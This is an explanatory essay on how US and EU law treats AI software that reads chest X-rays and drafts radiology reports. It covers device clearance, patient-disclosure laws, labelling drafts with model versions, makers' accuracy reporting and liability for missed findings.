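The maker's intended purpose for software mainly determines whether a regulator checks it before people use it. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Act exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but not software intended to analyse medical images. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) defines a device similarly and bases the intended purpose on the maker's label, instructions and promotional material.

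Suppose the film of the invented 68-year-old goes to two programs, and both report a nodule in the left upper lung. One is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest films. DeepHealth sells it for that purpose, so it is a medical device and needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other is a general-purpose chatbot. Its maker states that it isn't for diagnosis and so can argue that it isn't a medical device, even though both programs gave the patient the same finding.

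There is a reasonable case for this rule. People look up symptoms in search engines, and few would want search engines to need approval as diagnostic tools. The rule also spares makers of general products from having to prove them safe for every possible use. But it relies on the assumption that a maker's stated purpose roughly matches what the product does. That assumption is weaker when a chatbot will write a full radiology report on request and its maker knows how many people ask it about their health.

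A disclaimer doesn't necessarily settle whether a chatbot has a medical purpose, because the FDA's rule on intended use (21 CFR 801.4) looks at the maker's objective intent, which advertising and public statements can reveal. Musk's invitation to submit scans would weaken a company's claim that its chatbot has no such purpose. Georgetown Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims* describes a separate risk, that medical claims could break laws against practising medicine without a licence.

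A chatbot maker's disclaimer doesn't exempt other companies from medical device rules. A start-up that builds an X-ray reader on a commercial chatbot and sells it for diagnosis has made a medical device. Similarly, under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act (2024/1689), a firm becomes responsible as the provider if it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose.

### Approval in the United States

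The FDA has cleared many programs that detect particular abnormalities, but it does not appear to have cleared any yet that draft a full report from an image. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the agency cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay in September. Like the report-writing systems, Chest XRay is built on a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), but it outputs marked locations that a radiologist can check one by one.

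Two companies have FDA breakthrough status for software that drafts radiology reports. The FDA gave it in June 2026 to Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The reports would cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same status for its drafting software in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

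Breakthrough status gives a device's maker closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but it is not approval, and the maker still has to show that the product works. The status is for devices that could offer better diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. As of late November, First Read was still investigational, and Mall and colleagues state that neither Harrison.Rad 1 nor 1.5 has clearance for clinical use in any country.

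The usual route to clearance may also be a poor fit for these products. Under the 510(k) process, which DeepHealth used, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Many existing devices mark nodules, but there is no obvious equivalent for a program that describes everything on the film, including what is absent. The FDA would also have to decide how many kinds of error the maker must measure.

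Some drafting tools don't read the image themselves. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, takes findings from whichever AI models a radiology practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's own report template, according to *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The draft can include only the findings it receives. If none of the chosen models checks for rib fractures, the draft won't mention one, and a reader may take the omission to mean that the ribs are normal.

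Hospitals can also build their own models, as Northwestern did. The FDA's rules are mainly about products that companies sell, so it is less clear how they apply to a model that a hospital system builds for its own radiologists.

### Approval in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Under Rule 11, software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside body, called a notified body, must assess products in any of these classes before sale. A report-drafting model would almost certainly fall under this rule. Article 5 exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself if certain conditions are met, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

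An AI system that needs a notified body's assessment as a medical device also counts as high-risk under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act. Its maker must manage risks, document training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 14 names automation bias as something those people must be able to keep in mind. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest, so makers and hospitals planning around the date need to check which one is in force.

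General-purpose chatbots face much lighter duties. Companies that release general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. The Act's transparency rules also require chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, but neither duty involves testing how well the chatbot reads X-rays.

### Telling the patient

American states have started to require notices to patients, and two of the largest have different rules for text that a clinician has checked.

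| Law | In force since | Who must tell the patient | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health | A licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message |
| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes | None for text that a practitioner has reviewed |
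| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Providers who use AI in relation to a health service or treatment | In an emergency, the notice can come later |

Suppose a model drafts a chest X-ray report, and a radiologist corrects it, signs it and releases it to the patient. In California, the radiologist doesn't have to tell the patient about the model, because a licensed provider reviewed the text. In Texas, the radiologist probably does. SB 1188 makes review a condition of using AI for diagnosis, so review doesn't remove the duty to disclose. HB 149 is less clear, because it uses a notice written for people who interact with an AI system, and the patient never interacts with the draft.

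When AB 3030 does apply, the message must also explain how to reach a human. The law covers health providers, not technology companies, so it doesn't affect what ChatGPT tells a patient at home. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to AI developers, but it only bars their products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

California's exemption sensibly rewards hospitals for having somebody check the text. A radiologist who signs a report takes responsibility for every word, whoever drafted it. A notice on every report might also worry patients whose reports are good, or become so routine that nobody reads it. It also gives patients little to act on, because few people can check a report against the image.

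But AB 3030's exemption doesn't specify how carefully the provider must read, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that some reviewers will accept errors they would not have made alone. Patients who know that software wrote the first draft have more reason to question a report that doesn't fit their symptoms. If hospitals hide this, patients who learn of it only after a mistake may trust them less.

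Hayley Briody of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland and colleagues surveyed patients at a hospital, and 993 of the 1,034 who answered the question (96.0%) wanted hospitals to tell patients when they use AI to report images. AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports* adds that 53.4% preferred written notice. Although the questionnaire was voluntary, as Silverberg notes in an account for the Radiological Society of North America, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that patients should be told, 96% is hard to dismiss.

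The case for telling patients seems stronger, if the notice is short. One line in the report, naming the radiologist who checked the draft, would answer most of the objections. It would be much less burdensome than a separate consent form, and less alarming.

### Recording the draft in the report

A line in the report also serves the doctors who use it later. It might read:

> First draft: ExampleRad version 2.3. Edited and approved by Dr A. Khan, 4 December 2026.

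The version number matters because a model can change while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did when its disclaimers disappeared. If a hospital discovers that an update three weeks earlier made a model more likely to miss small pneumothoraces, it needs to find every report the model has drafted since. Without a version number in each record, somebody would have to reconstruct the list from software logs, which may no longer exist.

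Keeping the unedited draft as well would help. Radiologists sign some drafts unchanged and edit others, so "AI-drafted" can describe anything from an untouched draft to one the radiologist largely rewrote. If a signed report contains a mistake, only the original draft can show whether the model or the radiologist introduced it. None of the three state laws requires keeping that draft.

The label would also help researchers keep AI errors out of their data. Once hospitals' archives contain AI drafts that radiologists barely changed, a model trained and tested on those reports could learn from its own mistakes and score well for repeating them. With a label, developers could leave such reports out.

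### What the maker should tell the hospital

A hospital can't judge a product from a single accuracy figure, because the figure depends on which patients were tested. AIRead's reports of a lung opacity, for example, would be right much less often in a clinic where most patients are well than in the Seoul emergency department. A maker should state who the test patients were, how common each finding was among them, and what the reference standard was. It should also report fabrications and omissions separately for each important finding, since a low hallucination rate may cover only invented comparisons.

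Article 13 of the AI Act will require part of this from makers of high-risk systems. Their instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe any changes the maker planned in advance.

The FDA handles planned changes through a predetermined change control plan. When the maker first applies, it describes future updates and how it will test them, and it can then make those updates without a new application. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so Alshahrani and Behzad go too far in arguing that the December 2024 final guidance on these plans and a January 2025 draft guidance make controlling hallucinations a continuing obligation. A hospital is still in a better position with a device covered by such a plan than with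 a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker may replace the model at any time and publishes no error rates for chest films.

### Advice from professional bodies

Radiology societies have concentrated on products that departments buy. A January 2024 joint statement by the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America and their Canadian, European and Australasian counterparts covers how to develop, purchase, implement and monitor AI tools. Its main practical advice is that departments should evaluate a tool in their own setting and keep monitoring it after installation, which is hard to do with a chatbot whose version they don't control. The statement has little guidance for a patient who is about to upload a scan.

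Doctors are divided about patients using AI to interpret their test results. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, nearly half of physicians strongly opposed patients doing this for radiology or pathology results without a physician, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. More than 81% of the physicians surveyed used AI in their own practices, though mostly to summarise research and write clinical notes. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that the trend was "generally healthy", but that correcting a chatbot's advice can take up ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment.

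### Who answers for a missed error?

In the United States, if the draft report on the 68-year-old omitted the lung nodule, the radiologist signed it, and the patient turned out to have cancer a year later, the patient would most likely sue the radiologist for malpractice. The court would ask whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the nodule, and it would be a weak defence that the software missed it too. The Federation of State Medical Boards similarly advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its output. The hospital may also be liable, either as the radiologist's employer or for how it chose and supervised the software.

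A claim against the maker is possible but harder. The patient would have to show that the product was defective, and the maker could argue that it sold a draft for a radiologist to check. The type of approval also affects whether a patient can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. An earlier decision, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), left such claims open for devices cleared through the 510(k) process.

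This arrangement puts most of the legal risk on the radiologist, who has the least control over the model. Radiologists can't retrain it and may not know its error rates, and their department may expect them to read faster because of the drafts. But the radiologist is the only person who looks at both the film and the text before anyone acts on them, and making someone else liable for missed errors would weaken the radiologist's reason to look carefully. Sharing liability according to what each party could have prevented seems fairer. The maker would be liable for an undisclosed weakness, the hospital for setting an unrealistic reading speed, and the radiologist for missing a plainly visible nodule.

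European law will soon shift some of the risk to makers. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the product was defective once the injured person shows that a defect is likely. Makers can also be liable for defects that their later updates introduce.

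When a patient acts on a chatbot's answer alone, there is no reviewer to hold responsible. A patient who skipped a CT scan because ChatGPT called an X-ray normal would have to bring any claim against OpenAI, which could reply that it had warned users not to rely on ChatGPT for medical advice.
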